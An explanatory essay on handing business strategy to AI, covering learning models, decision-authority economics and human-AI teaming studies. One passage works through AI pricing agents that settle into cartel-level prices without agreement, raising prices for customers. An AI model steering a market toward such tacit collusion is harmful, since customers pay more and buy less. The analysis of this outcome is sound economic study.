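Each AI can choose from three business models, each a plan for how much to sell. Under the low-output plan, a firm sells 22.5 units, half of what a monopolist would sell. If both firms do this, they make the largest possible joint profit. Under the middle plan, a firm sells 30 units. If both firms do this, neither can gain by changing its output alone. Under the high-output plan, a firm sells 45 units. If both firms do this, the price falls to the cost of production.

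| Firm's own plan | Profit if the rival sells 22.5 | Profit if the rival sells 30 | Profit if the rival sells 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (22.5) | 1,013 | 844 | 506 |
| Middle (30) | 1,125 | 900 | 450 |
| High (45) | 1,013 | 675 | 0 |

For example, if a firm sells 30 units and its rival sells 22.5, the price is 100 − 52.5 = $47.50. The firm earns $37.50 per unit, or $1,125 in total. The middle plan is therefore the best reply to a low-output rival.

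The AIs don't know this table. They see only a price each month, and it is noisy. In 90% of months it is the price *P* that the formula gives. Otherwise it is one of the other five prices that can occur in this market, each with a 2% chance. The six possible prices ($55, $47.50, $40, $32.50, $25 and $10) add up to 210, so

average price = 0.9 × *P* + 0.02 × (210 − *P*).

When both firms choose low output, *P* is $55, the average price is $52.60, and each firm earns 42.6 × 22.5, or about 959 a month. If one firm switched to the middle plan and its rival did not react, *P* would be $47.50, the average price would be $46, and the firm that switched would earn 36 × 30, or 1,080 a month.

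Each AI starts with a guess about every plan, which carries as much weight as 24 months of experience. For the low-output plan, it is as if the AI had seen ten months at a price of $55, ten at $47.50, and one at each of the four other prices. The average is $47.19, which gives a forecast profit of 837. The guess for the middle plan gives the same extra weight to $40 and $32.50, and the guess for the high-output plan gives it to $25 and $10. Both AIs choose low output because it has the highest forecast profit.

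| Plan | Starting forecast | Forecast after long experience | True average profit if the rival stays at 22.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 837 | 959 | 959 |
| Middle | 778 | 778 | 1,080 |
| High | 534 | 534 | 1,026 |

Only the low-output forecast changes. It reaches about 935 after 100 typical months and keeps rising towards 959. The forecast for the middle plan stays at 778 because neither firm tries it. Each AI is now right about the plan it uses, so its data give it no reason to switch, although switching would earn the firm about 120 more a month.

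The firms end up charging cartel prices without having agreed to anything, because each AI underestimates what it would earn by selling more. In textbook accounts of lasting collusion, each firm instead keeps its price high because its rival would otherwise retaliate.

The untried plan is also better only for a firm that uses it alone. If both firms switched, each would earn about 882, less than before. The routine mainly hurts customers, who buy 45,000 machines a month at about $55 when they could have bought 60,000 at about $40.

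### What the theorem proves

The general result covers any number of firms. For any margin of error, however small, there is with probability 1 a date after which every AI picks the best option according to its own forecasts, and the probabilities it gives to its own future results are within that margin of the true ones. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept Fudenberg and Levine (1993) defined for games in general in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Everyone's beliefs are right about what happens, but they may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently.

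The proof assumes that one of the AI's forecasting rules is correct about the results the firm will see, and that the AI gives this rule some weight from the beginning. Rules that predict badly lose weight as results come in. A 1995 theorem by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer then ensures that the AI's forecasts of what it will observe converge on the truth. Its choices are the best by its own forecasts because Neshenko and Ryall define the AI that way. Looking only *T* periods ahead adds an error, but a limited one. By its own forecasts, the most the AI could gain in the long run from a single different choice is

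2 × *M* × δ^(*T*+1) ÷ (1 − δ),

where *M* is the largest profit or loss possible in one period and δ is today's value of a dollar received one period later. This limit shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

The theorem does not prove that the AI will miss anything, since the AI's forecasts could happen to be right about the untried options too. Nor does it prove that the routine will be profitable. If the starting guesses had put the middle plan first, both firms would have stayed with it and earned 882. Neshenko and Ryall stress that a market can settle quickly, long before the AIs have tried everything on their lists, but the theorem guarantees only that it will settle eventually, with no limit on how long that takes.

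### New combinations and new options

Firms in such a market can still innovate. Neshenko and Ryall distinguish innovations that were already on the AI's original list from those that someone had to add. Suppose a retailer's AI has information about cheap shops and high-quality shops. It can combine elements of both into a shop that sells fairly good products at fairly low prices, even if nobody has ever opened one. This is innovation within the frame, because the list includes every combination the AI could build from that information.

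Suppose the marketing staff discover that buyers disagree about what "quality" means. They add a way to record these differences, along with plans for shops that serve one type of buyer. Opening such a shop would be a frame-expanding innovation, because the AI could not have chosen it before. Recording a new kind of result, such as regulatory risk, also expands the frame, but giving the AI more of the sales figures it already uses does not.

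The frame includes only what the whole system can act on, though a language model inside it may be able to describe much more. If asked for ideas, the model might suggest turning the appliance company's toaster hall into a repair workshop. But if the system has no template for selling repairs and no way to forecast the income, the workshop is outside the frame, and someone at the company has to add it.

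When a manager adds an option, the AI also needs new forecasting rules and starting guesses for it, and learning begins again. Rivals' systems may encounter results they had no category for and add those results to their own lists. Once the additions and surprises stop, the market settles into another routine, which may be better or worse for the firm than the previous one.

The manager plays a surprisingly small part in this. In the version where she keeps looking for new business models, she has a fixed chance of success in each period, and each success is a random draw from the options her AI lacks. The mathematics would work just as well if a random number generator drew from a longer list, although Neshenko and Ryall describe human innovation as a directed search.

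### Why a successful manager may leave the routine alone

Having the power to disrupt a routine doesn't give a manager a reason to use it. Suppose she could pay for a search that might find a cheaper way of working. In Neshenko and Ryall's model, she should do so only if

*h* × δ^*d* × (2*w* − 1) × *s* ÷ (1 − δ) > *K* + *h* × (1 − δ^*d*) × *V*.

The left side is the expected gain. The search succeeds with probability *h*, the market takes *d* periods to settle again, and the new method saves *s* in each period after that. With probability *w* the market returns to high prices and the firm keeps the saving. Otherwise competition breaks out and the firm loses the same amount, so the formula contains 2*w* − 1. If she thinks competition is at least as likely as a return to high prices, she should never search.

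On the right, *K* covers the cost of the search and of any disruption or retaliation, and *V* is the present value of carrying on as before. The proof subtracts *V* from the expected value of searching and rearranges. Because *V* appears only on the cost side, a high enough *V* always makes searching a bad idea.

One of the two coffee machine firms earns 959 a month, so *V* is about 95,900 if δ is 0.99 a month. A search costs 500 and has a 50% chance of finding a way to save $8 a machine, or 180 a month. The market would take a year to settle, with an 80% chance of returning to high prices. The expected gain is about 4,790 and the cost is about 5,950, so the manager decides not to search. If her firm earned only 300 a month, the cost would be about 2,200 and she would search. She should not search if the firm earns more than about 755 a month.

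This result depends heavily on the assumption that the firm earns nothing during the *d* periods in which the market settles. *K* already includes a charge for poor performance in those periods. If the firm kept half of its usual income while the market settled, the cost would fall to about 3,220, and even the manager earning 959 a month would search.

The formula also understates how much a manager could lose. Neshenko and Ryall say competition drives profits almost to zero, but their equation deducts only the value of the saving. A manager who might lose her whole income in a price war has much more reason to leave things alone than one who would lose only the saving. Their conclusion that success discourages disruption is therefore plausible, but the fear of a price war supports it better than the cost of waiting does.

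Firms that can raise money cheaply should be more willing to search, because they give more weight to distant gains. Neshenko and Ryall predict that utilities, conglomerates and state-backed companies would therefore produce an unusually large share of radical new business models. They also expect newcomers to do more of this work, because newcomers have no profitable routine to protect. But their model contains no newcomers, so a manager who declines to search never loses her market to one.

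### Would a better AI try the other plan?

Trying an option that looks worse can make sense, because the result may be useful for years. Neshenko and Ryall's AI can account for this only within its *T* periods, and in the two-firm example it compares just one month's profits.

Suppose the AI estimated a 20% chance that the middle plan would earn 1,080 and an 80% chance that it would earn about 703, for the same average of 778. A one-month trial that showed which figure was right would cost 959 − 778 = 181 on average, but it would also give a 20% chance of earning 121 more in every later month, worth about 24 a month. The trial would pay for itself in eight months, so the AI would run it if it planned 20 months ahead but not if it planned only five months ahead.

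Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium*, found that long-lived, very patient learners end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. In the coffee machine market, both firms would then use the middle plan. The result doesn't carry over directly, because the learners in the paper meet random opponents, while the two firms face each other every month. But it suggests that more patient AIs might abandon the routine, leaving both firms poorer and their customers better off.

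An AI may also work out what an untried plan would earn. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, give the example of an international agency that tells two countries to grant monopolies to foreign investors. Now and then one country refuses, and all the investment goes to the other. The agency concludes that refusing is ruinous. But if both countries refused, the investors would still come and each country would be better off. An agency that knew the investors' profits could deduce this without having both countries refuse.

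The AIs in the two-firm example cannot make such deductions, because they treat the three plans as unrelated. A human analyst who knew how buyers respond to price would see that selling 7,500 more machines would lower the price by $7.50, and that the middle plan would therefore pay. Current language models can easily do this calculation too. The general theorem allows for forecasting rules that link one plan to another, so an AI with good rules might never get stuck. It would still have to learn how buyers respond, for example from sales of a similar product.

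A test of real models gives some support to the worry about short-sightedness. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had language models play a business school simulation in which a battery company divides its research budget between an established technology and a new one over eight years. They disguised the names so the models could not recall published solutions. The score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. Several models from early 2025 beat the average of 249 MBA students. Stronger models from later that year, including GPT-5, scored below the students because they neglected the new technology, although they made good profits from the established one. Telling them to focus on the new technology helped only slightly.

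This is a different kind of lock-in, because the models favoured the old business without having learned to do so from months of results. The standard instructions also did not name a goal, so a model that reasonably assumed the goal was profit lost marks. All these models are now about a year old or more.

### Who notices that an option is missing?

Neshenko and Ryall assume that people can sense that their picture of the world is incomplete and go looking for what is missing, whereas current AI cannot. They call this ability "awareness of unawareness". An AI can list things it might not know, but in their view it is only repeating phrases people use when they are uncertain, and the list doesn't redirect its search. As support, they give five abilities in which they say AI falls short of people, including causal reasoning, learning from a few examples and setting its own goals.

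The research Neshenko and Ryall cite for these gaps dates from 2024 or earlier, before an AI model solved an Erdős problem with tools that mathematicians had thought far-fetched. However, that model started with a precise question, whereas a manager may have to notice that a question exists. Neshenko and Ryall leave open whether the human advantage will last. They say in a footnote that their argument doesn't depend on it, because a manager who merely knows something her AI doesn't can still expand the frame.

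Their practical advice weakens the assumption further. They recommend that managers review the frame when forecasts are repeatedly wrong, when the system repeatedly breaks its limits, or after a market shock. Software can check for all three. But in a self-confirming equilibrium the forecasts are accurate, so neither an alarm for forecasting errors nor a manager reading the same reports would detect a problem. The manager is more likely to find the missing option outside the reports, perhaps from a customer who keeps asking whether the company repairs toasters. An AI could also find it there if the company let it read the customer's letters and add options to its own list.

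### People in the same trap

Neshenko and Ryall point out that firms run entirely by people can get stuck in the same way. They cite a study of an American carmaker's electronic components division, which *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes. Plant supervisors had to keep every worker and machine busy, so they would not stop a line to fix the cause of a fault. The faults continued, output suffered, and the pressure to keep the line running grew. Managers tend to blame poor results on workers' lack of effort or discipline. Pushing people harder raises output for a while, which seems to prove the managers right.

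The plants escaped after a new manufacturing manager arrived from an electronics firm. He found that one product spent 18 days in the plant, which added value to it for only 0.5% of that time. The division then made every plant calculate this percentage. Between 1988 and 1995, the average time to make a product fell from about 15 days to less than one, and the division no longer needed two of the five new factories it had planned. In Neshenko and Ryall's terms, the manager expanded the frame by adding a new kind of result to record.

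The same manager later tried to reform product development and largely failed. Engineers had to learn new tools while meeting their old deadlines, so they abandoned much of the new process. In the plants, the first pilot site had more than halved its production time within a year, but a new way of designing products might take several years to show results. Repenning and Sterman chose these two projects because one succeeded dramatically and the other failed, so we can't tell from their study how often people escape. But the same person led both, which suggests that quick feedback mattered at least as much as any human ability to see what was missing.

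Laboratory evidence also links the trap to limited feedback. In *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment* (Fudenberg and Vespa, 2019), people repeatedly chose whether to enter or stay out of a game. Some kept one role throughout, while others drew a new role each round, so they experienced both. In theory, a mistaken habit of staying out could last only among people who kept the same role, and the results supported this.

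### From the model to real markets

Neshenko and Ryall derived their results mathematically and did not test them on data from real firms. They know of no AI system that runs a firm's strategy from start to finish. Their model also requires every firm to hand over its strategy completely and follow the AI's choice every time. *Can AI Do Strategy?* points to algorithmic trading, where competition pushed firms to hand decisions to machines fairly quickly once they could measure that the machines did better. Feedback on strategy is slower and less certain, so delegation on that scale may be a long way off.

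Real markets also change. In the model, the probability of each result depends only on what all the firms choose. A new technology, a recession or a shift in taste would change these probabilities and make old forecasts wrong. Fudenberg and Levine note that where conditions shift from time to time, it is worth experimenting indefinitely.

Neshenko and Ryall describe the assumption that one of the AI's forecasting rules is correct as generous to AI, but it also helps to produce the routine. If all the rules were somewhat wrong, the AI would keep getting surprises, and some of them might lead it to try something else.

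If a real market settled in this way, outsiders might not notice. A firm could follow one business model, such as "research and launch new products", for decades and still bring out something new every year. To detect the routine, an investigator would need the firm's internal records of what its AI forecast, what then happened, which business models were on its list and when the firm first used each one. Even these records would not show what the untried options would have earned.

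## Which decisions should be left to AI, and how can people keep their part?

Firms don't have to hand their whole strategy to AI, and few will. The appliance company could let AI order its stock, take the AI's advice on whom to hire, and leave the choice of a new market to people. Economists have modelled how a firm should divide decisions this way, and the best division depends on more than whether the person or the AI is more accurate.

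### How better forecasts change the judgment a firm needs

In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) consider a choice between a safe action and a risky one that pays off only in good conditions. A machine can sometimes detect whether conditions are good. When it can't, the firm takes the safe action. People contribute judgment, which here means noticing what the machine has missed, either a hidden opportunity that raises the risky action's payoff or a hidden cost that lowers it.

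Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the toasters earns $3 million a year. Coffee machines would earn $6 million if demand is strong and lose $4 million if it is weak, and each is equally likely. The average is $1 million, so without a forecast the company keeps its toasters.

The sales director then learns that a hotel chain will place a large order if the coffee machines prove popular, which would add $5 million to the profit from strong demand. The average profit rises to $3.5 million, so the company should switch. But if the AI has already forecast demand, her discovery doesn't affect the decision, because the company would switch after a strong forecast and not after a weak one.

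A hidden cost works the other way. A patent claim that would take $5 million out of a successful launch matters only after a forecast of strong demand, since otherwise the company keeps its toasters regardless. If *e* is the probability that the machine can forecast demand, then in millions of dollars

value of finding the opportunity = (1 − *e*) × (3.5 − 3)

value of finding the cost = (*e* ÷ 2) × (3 − 1).

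With a machine that can forecast demand 20% of the time, finding a hidden opportunity is worth $400,000 on average, and finding a hidden cost is worth $200,000. If the machine can forecast demand 80% of the time, those values change to $100,000 and $800,000. Better prediction therefore makes judgment about hidden opportunities less valuable and judgment about hidden costs more valuable.

Agrawal and colleagues apply this to radiology, where the safe action is an invasive procedure to identify a mass and the risky one is to wait for more symptoms. Better scan readings let doctors wait more often. Their judgment then matters most for patients who seem able to wait but have some other reason not to.

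The result fits poorly with the idea that people's special strength is seeing opportunities that others miss. Where machines forecast well, that strength loses value, and people become more useful for saying no. It keeps its value where nobody can forecast, as with a new kind of product. The model also assumes that only people can find hidden information, although an AI that reads the company's legal correspondence might well find the patent claim first.

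### Why the right to decide can make people work harder

People also need a reason to look for hidden drawbacks, and Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed in 1997 that authority can provide one. In their model, a boss who keeps formal authority but knows little does best to accept an informed subordinate's proposal, so the subordinate has real authority. If the boss gives up formal authority too, the subordinate works harder to find good options because she knows nobody will overrule her. But she will then choose the option she likes best, even if the boss would prefer another.

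*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to a firm that can give authority to a person or an AI. With probability *E*, the AI effortlessly finds out what every option is worth and picks the best one for the firm. The person's probability of finding out depends on how hard she works. She picks her own favourite, which gives the firm a fraction α of the best option's value. If only one of them finds out, the other accepts that one's choice, and if neither does, the firm does nothing.

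Let *e*ₕ be the person's chance of finding out when she has authority, and *e*ₐ her chance when the AI has it. As a share of the best option's value, the firm can expect

with the person in charge: *e*ₕ × α + (1 − *e*ₕ) × *E*

with the AI in charge: *E* + (1 − *E*) × *e*ₐ × α.

She works less when the AI is in charge, because her findings then count only if the AI has found nothing. Rearranging the two lines shows that the AI should decide if

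(1 − *E*) ÷ (1 − *E*/α) ≥ *e*ₕ ÷ *e*ₐ.

This applies when *E* is below α. If *E* is at least α, the AI should always decide.

Suppose a product manager at the appliance company would find the answer 60% of the time without AI, and the AI finds it half the time. The company's favourite option is worth $1 million to the company and hers is worth $900,000, but the company's favourite gives her only half as much satisfaction as her own. If the burden of her effort rises with the square of that effort, she finds the answer 45% of the time when she is in charge and 30% when the AI is.

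| Who decides | What the company can expect |
|---|---|
| The manager, with no AI | $540,000 |
| The AI, with the manager's findings as a fallback | $635,000 |
| The manager, with the AI's findings as a fallback | $680,000 |

The company should leave the decision to her, even though the AI's aims are closer to the company's, because having the decision motivates her to work harder. If she worked just as hard with the AI in charge, giving the AI the decision would be worth $702,500, and the company should do that instead. In this example, the AI should take over once it finds the answer more than 87.5% of the time.

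A better AI can leave the firm worse off. Without AI, a very keen manager always finds the answer and earns the company $900,000. With the same AI as a fallback, she relaxes and finds the answer only 75% of the time, and the company's expected gain falls to $800,000. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may sometimes want a less reliable AI than it could have. It may even want an "antagonistic" one, biased towards choices the person dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them. That last idea ignores the people the decision affects, such as a loan applicant, to whom a lender could hardly justify a refusal by saying it had made its software worse to keep staff alert.

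Authority also lets people pursue aims they shouldn't have. In one of the paper's examples, a hiring manager can see qualities in an applicant that a CV doesn't show, but may also want to discriminate by race or sex. The case for giving people authority is weakest where their private aims do the most harm. It also weakens as AI improves, and today's systems find good answers far more often than those of 2020 did.

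### What it costs to have no defensible reason

Neither model includes the cost of a decision that nobody can defend, even if it is correct. An invented lender shows how large this cost can be. It makes 10,000 loan decisions a year, and each error costs $1,000. Its staff get 6% of decisions wrong and an AI gets 4% wrong, so the AI saves $200,000 a year.

Now 300 people contest the AI's decision to refuse them. The lender can't give them a defensible reason, and each case costs it $1,000 in staff time, complaints and settlements.

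| Arrangement | Cost of errors | Cost of contested refusals | Saving compared with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide | $600,000 | $0 | – |
| AI decides, with no defensible reason | $400,000 | $300,000 | −$100,000 |
| AI decides, and staff give recorded, true criteria at $200 a case | $400,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |

The AI's greater accuracy is worth only $20 a decision, so 200 contested refusals, or 2% of all decisions, are enough to cancel the gain. A simpler scoring system with rules anyone could read would do as well as the last arrangement if it made errors in 4.6% of cases and its reasons cost nothing to produce. A lender may therefore have good financial grounds for choosing a slightly less accurate system.

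The example is biased towards the staff because it assumes that their refusals cost nothing to defend. If people contested those refusals just as often, and each case also cost $200 to answer, the AI with recorded criteria would save the full $200,000. Some errors also cost more than others. A lender loses some interest by refusing a good customer, but can lose most of the loan by lending to a bad one.

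The criteria also have to be true. Staff could invent a plausible reason for less than $200, but American lenders must state the factors they actually used. A false reason doesn't help the applicant either. If the lender cites her credit card debt but really refused her because she hadn't been in her job long, she may pay off the card and be refused again.

### Tests for handing over a decision

A lender can do these sums only if it knows how often its AI is wrong. To find out, it needs a way to tell good results from bad, and it needs many results soon. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 4% error rate and a 6% one, it would need to score about 1,900 decisions by the AI and as many by its staff.

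The firm will also make mistakes while it is finding out, so it matters whether it can reverse them. If the firm has a duty to give reasons for a decision, that counts against delegating it when true reasons are hard or impossible to produce. Finally, a low average error rate is a poor guide when most of the value lies in rare successes, as venture capital firms found when their data tools picked more companies that survived but fewer that became major successes.

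| Test | Stock ordering | Hiring | Credit | Entering a new market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the firm check the result? | Yes, from sales and leftover stock | Partly, since it never sees how rejected applicants would have done | Partly, since it never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid | Barely, with one case and no comparison |
| How soon? | Weeks | Months or years | Months or years | Years |
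| Can it reverse a mistake? | Usually | With difficulty | It can reconsider a refusal but may not recover a bad loan | Rarely |
| Who is owed reasons? | Only managers | Applicants | Applicants | The board, investors and staff |
| Does the value lie in rare successes? | No | Sometimes | No | Often |

Stock ordering passes every test. The appliance company could let an AI spend up to $50,000 a week on parts without asking anyone. If it buys too many heating elements in March, the factory will use the extra ones in April.

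Credit is a mixed case. A lender can split applications the way Buijsman's health insurer splits claims, with AI approving the clear applications and staff deciding the rest on criteria they can state. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview about a study of loan decisions, the researcher reports that performance improves when lenders design how people and the algorithm interact instead of leaving it informal.

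In hiring, AI does better as an adviser. It can search for candidates and summarise their applications, while a manager makes the choice and gives the reasons. The manager may also discriminate, so the firm could have her write down her criteria before she sees any names or the AI's ranking, and later compare her choices with those criteria.

Entering a new market fails nearly every test for leaving a decision to AI. People get little practice at such decisions either, so the argument for leaving them to people is that somebody has to commit the money and answer for the result. AI's forecasts are also likely to be weak in a market that has produced little data, so Agrawal and colleagues' reasoning implies that judgment about hidden opportunities is still quite valuable there.

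In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar divides decisions in much the same way. He recommends using AI when results are verifiable and feedback is quick, and keeping human oversight when stakes are high and feedback is weak. Sako adds that whether AI can do strategy well is a separate question from whether people want it to. A firm could find that AI does strategy well and still decide, on principle, to keep some choices for people.

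### When a person and an AI beat both

Many firms hope to avoid choosing between people and AI by having them decide together. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) calls the pair complementary if it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. This standard is much harder to meet than outperforming the person alone.

The largest review so far is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents searched for peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI and extracted the results, producing 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it, so the average person with AI outscored about 70% of people working alone.

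Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the pairs did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024, in 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. In those experiments, the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out a split in the 2024 results. When the person was better alone, the pair beat the person by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, the AI will be the better partner in more pairs.

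The loan example helps explain why. Suppose a loan officer reviews all 10,000 of the AI's decisions, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's. She will be right and the AI wrong on 376 loans, while the reverse will be true of 576. If she overruled the AI every time they disagreed, errors would rise from 400 back to 600. She improves on the AI only if she is right more than half the times she overrules it, so she needs some sense of when to trust her own judgement.

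*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) builds this into a mathematical model of yes-or-no decisions. The model includes how well each partner's confidence tracks its accuracy and how strongly their errors are correlated. If the same difficult applications mislead both the officer and the AI, she can catch fewer of its mistakes.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much people could add to an AI's accuracy. They used 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, factual accuracy, reasoning over long texts and the detection of deception. The AI alone got 68.9% right. People were right on another 8.9% that the AI got wrong, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 77.8%. Sending each question to the person or the AI according to their confidence scored only 69.3%, because confidence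 was a poor guide to which one was right.

Comparing a pair with the better of its two partners is slightly unfair to the pair, because choosing the better partner after seeing their scores favours whichever one had good luck. A firm also can't always know beforehand which partner will be better. In an experiment that Lakhani describes in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, consultants using GPT-4 did 40% better on tasks within the AI's abilities and 20% worse on tasks outside them.

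Berger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, attribute the poor results found in the 2024 review partly to too little attention to human learning. That is plausible, since a loan officer who never hears which loans went bad can't learn when to overrule the AI. But learning from feedback helps least with decisions like entering a new market, where the feedback takes years to arrive.

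Vaccaro and colleagues also found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This suggests giving people their own part instead of having them check everything the AI does. The finding is only a correlation, and they tested many such features without correcting for the chance of a false positive. The published experiments also don't cover the newest models. Even so, the finding fits the other evidence, because a person who does a separate part doesn't have to guess when the AI is wrong.

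### Ways of sharing a decision

Sako thinks people should keep the job of deciding what the problem is. She divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment, and thinks AI can take over much of the diagnosis, but someone has to choose the problem first. "How can we raise the margin on toasters?" and "What is the best use of this factory?" lead to different searches, and a good answer to the wrong question is of little use. Sako accepts that AI can suggest problems too, but expects people to choose among them because the right choice depends on the particular firm. She doesn't report an experiment that tests this argument.

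James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago who also contributed to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, proposes changing what AI systems show people. Commercial systems usually consider several views internally and then present one polished recommendation. In experiments by Evans's team, people who got a single credible recommendation felt confident but were poor at telling true new information from false. When the AI openly argued for or against their first opinion, they felt less sure but did much better. When two AIs argued in front of them, one on each side of their view, they did better and also judged their own performance more accurately.

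The appliance company could try this by having one AI argue for closing the toaster line and another for keeping it, while the directors watch and ask questions. The benefit might not carry over, because judgments about whether a statement is true are easier to score than judgments about strategy. Two copies of one model may also share blind spots even when they argue opposite sides.

Another approach is to build AI around a method for thinking about strategy. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes Aristotle, a system whose specialised assistants help managers state a theory of why a plan should work and then improve it. In December 2024, the researchers tested three of its ten assistants on 976 managers. Each manager wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years, then revised it with no AI, with ordinary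 GPT-4o or with the three assistants, which also ran on GPT-4o. Two experts rated every plan without knowing which of these the manager had used.

The table shows how much more each group's scores rose than those of managers without AI. An asterisk marks a difference statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Ordinary GPT-4o | Specialised assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rated by experts (1 to 5), all managers | +0.26* | −0.03 |
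| Managers' own estimate of the chance of success, all managers | +1.7 points | +3.3 points* |
| Quality, 184 people with ten or more years as managers | +0.20 | +0.42* |
| Confidence in their plan (1 to 7), same 184 people | +0.23 | +0.39* |
| Quality, 113 people with PhDs | +0.55 | +0.16 |
| Own estimate of the chance of success, same 113 people | +4.7 points* | +8.4 points* |

On average, the specialised assistants made managers more optimistic without improving their plans. Experienced managers' plans did improve, but their confidence in those plans rose by more than the average manager's did, so Camuffo and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that the improvement came without inflated confidence. These managers' stated tendency to defer to AI didn't rise significantly. The gap between +0.42 and +0.20 is about as large as the uncertainty in either number, so the trial doesn't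 show that the specialised system suits experienced managers better than an ordinary chatbot.

How people used the system may matter more than its design. Of those who consulted either AI, 39% asked only one question, and they were more likely to hand over the whole task than to ask for criticism. With the specialised assistants, experienced managers more often asked the AI to test and refine their ideas, while people with PhDs more often handed over the task.

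Changing how managers think doesn't necessarily improve their predictions. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people with experience of strategy decisions watched pitches for two start-ups on Kickstarter and predicted which would succeed. The one selling a water-filter bottle did well, and the one selling a charging and storage device for power sockets failed. Some participants had GPT-4o to help list pros and cons, and some had only three minutes for each start-up.

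Without a time limit, people who used AI considered 9.4 kinds of factor on average, compared with 4.1 for those who worked alone, but went into less detail on each. They also paid more attention to factors people tend to overlook, such as costs and competitors. Yet 66% of them picked the right start-up, compared with 62% of those without AI. Under time pressure, 65% of those with AI and 54% of those without it picked the right one. Neither difference was statistically significant.

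AI may still have helped. Combining the timed and untimed groups gives 65% with AI and 58% without, and a sample this size can't rule out a gain of 15 points or more. Because the experiment used only one pair of start-ups, it also can't distinguish foresight from a liking for water bottles. The researchers had told the AI to use only information from the videos, which kept it from making up facts but also from adding information about similar products.

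The side effects are more relevant to justification. People who used AI felt less ownership of their analysis, reported more information overload and remembered fewer of their own points. A director affected in these ways would have more reasons for closing the toaster line but more trouble defending them to the staff.

Evidence from real businesses suggests that the effect of AI advice depends heavily on who gets it. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a random group of Kenyan business owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp that they could ask anything about their business. On average, it made no clear difference to sales or profits. But according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, revenues and profits rose by 15% among owners who had been in the top half beforehand and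 fell by nearly 10% among the rest. If the stronger owners were better at picking out the advice that suited their business, then the part they kept in these decisions was judging what the AI suggested. Later models may give weaker owners fewer bad suggestions.

In a large company, the person who judges the advice may never see the original. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how doubts can disappear between the analysis and the final approval, which he calls "qualification attrition". An analyst at the appliance company might write that coffee machines will earn $3 million more a year if a supplier holds its price until 2029. The AI's summary moves the condition to the last line, a manager's briefing drops it, and the board approves the plan expecting the extra $3 million. Each step looks reasonable, and a more accurate AI would not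 have prevented the condition from being lost.

A one-page summary can keep the decisive condition and a 90-page report can bury it, so length doesn't explain why it gets lost. Hill recommends that executives limit what AI may decide, challenge how it has framed the question, rely on it only as far as the evidence supports, and make sure whoever approves a decision can see the grounds for it and answer for them. He hasn't tested the theory, but a company could do so cheaply by comparing the doubts in the analyst's original file with those in the paper its board approved.
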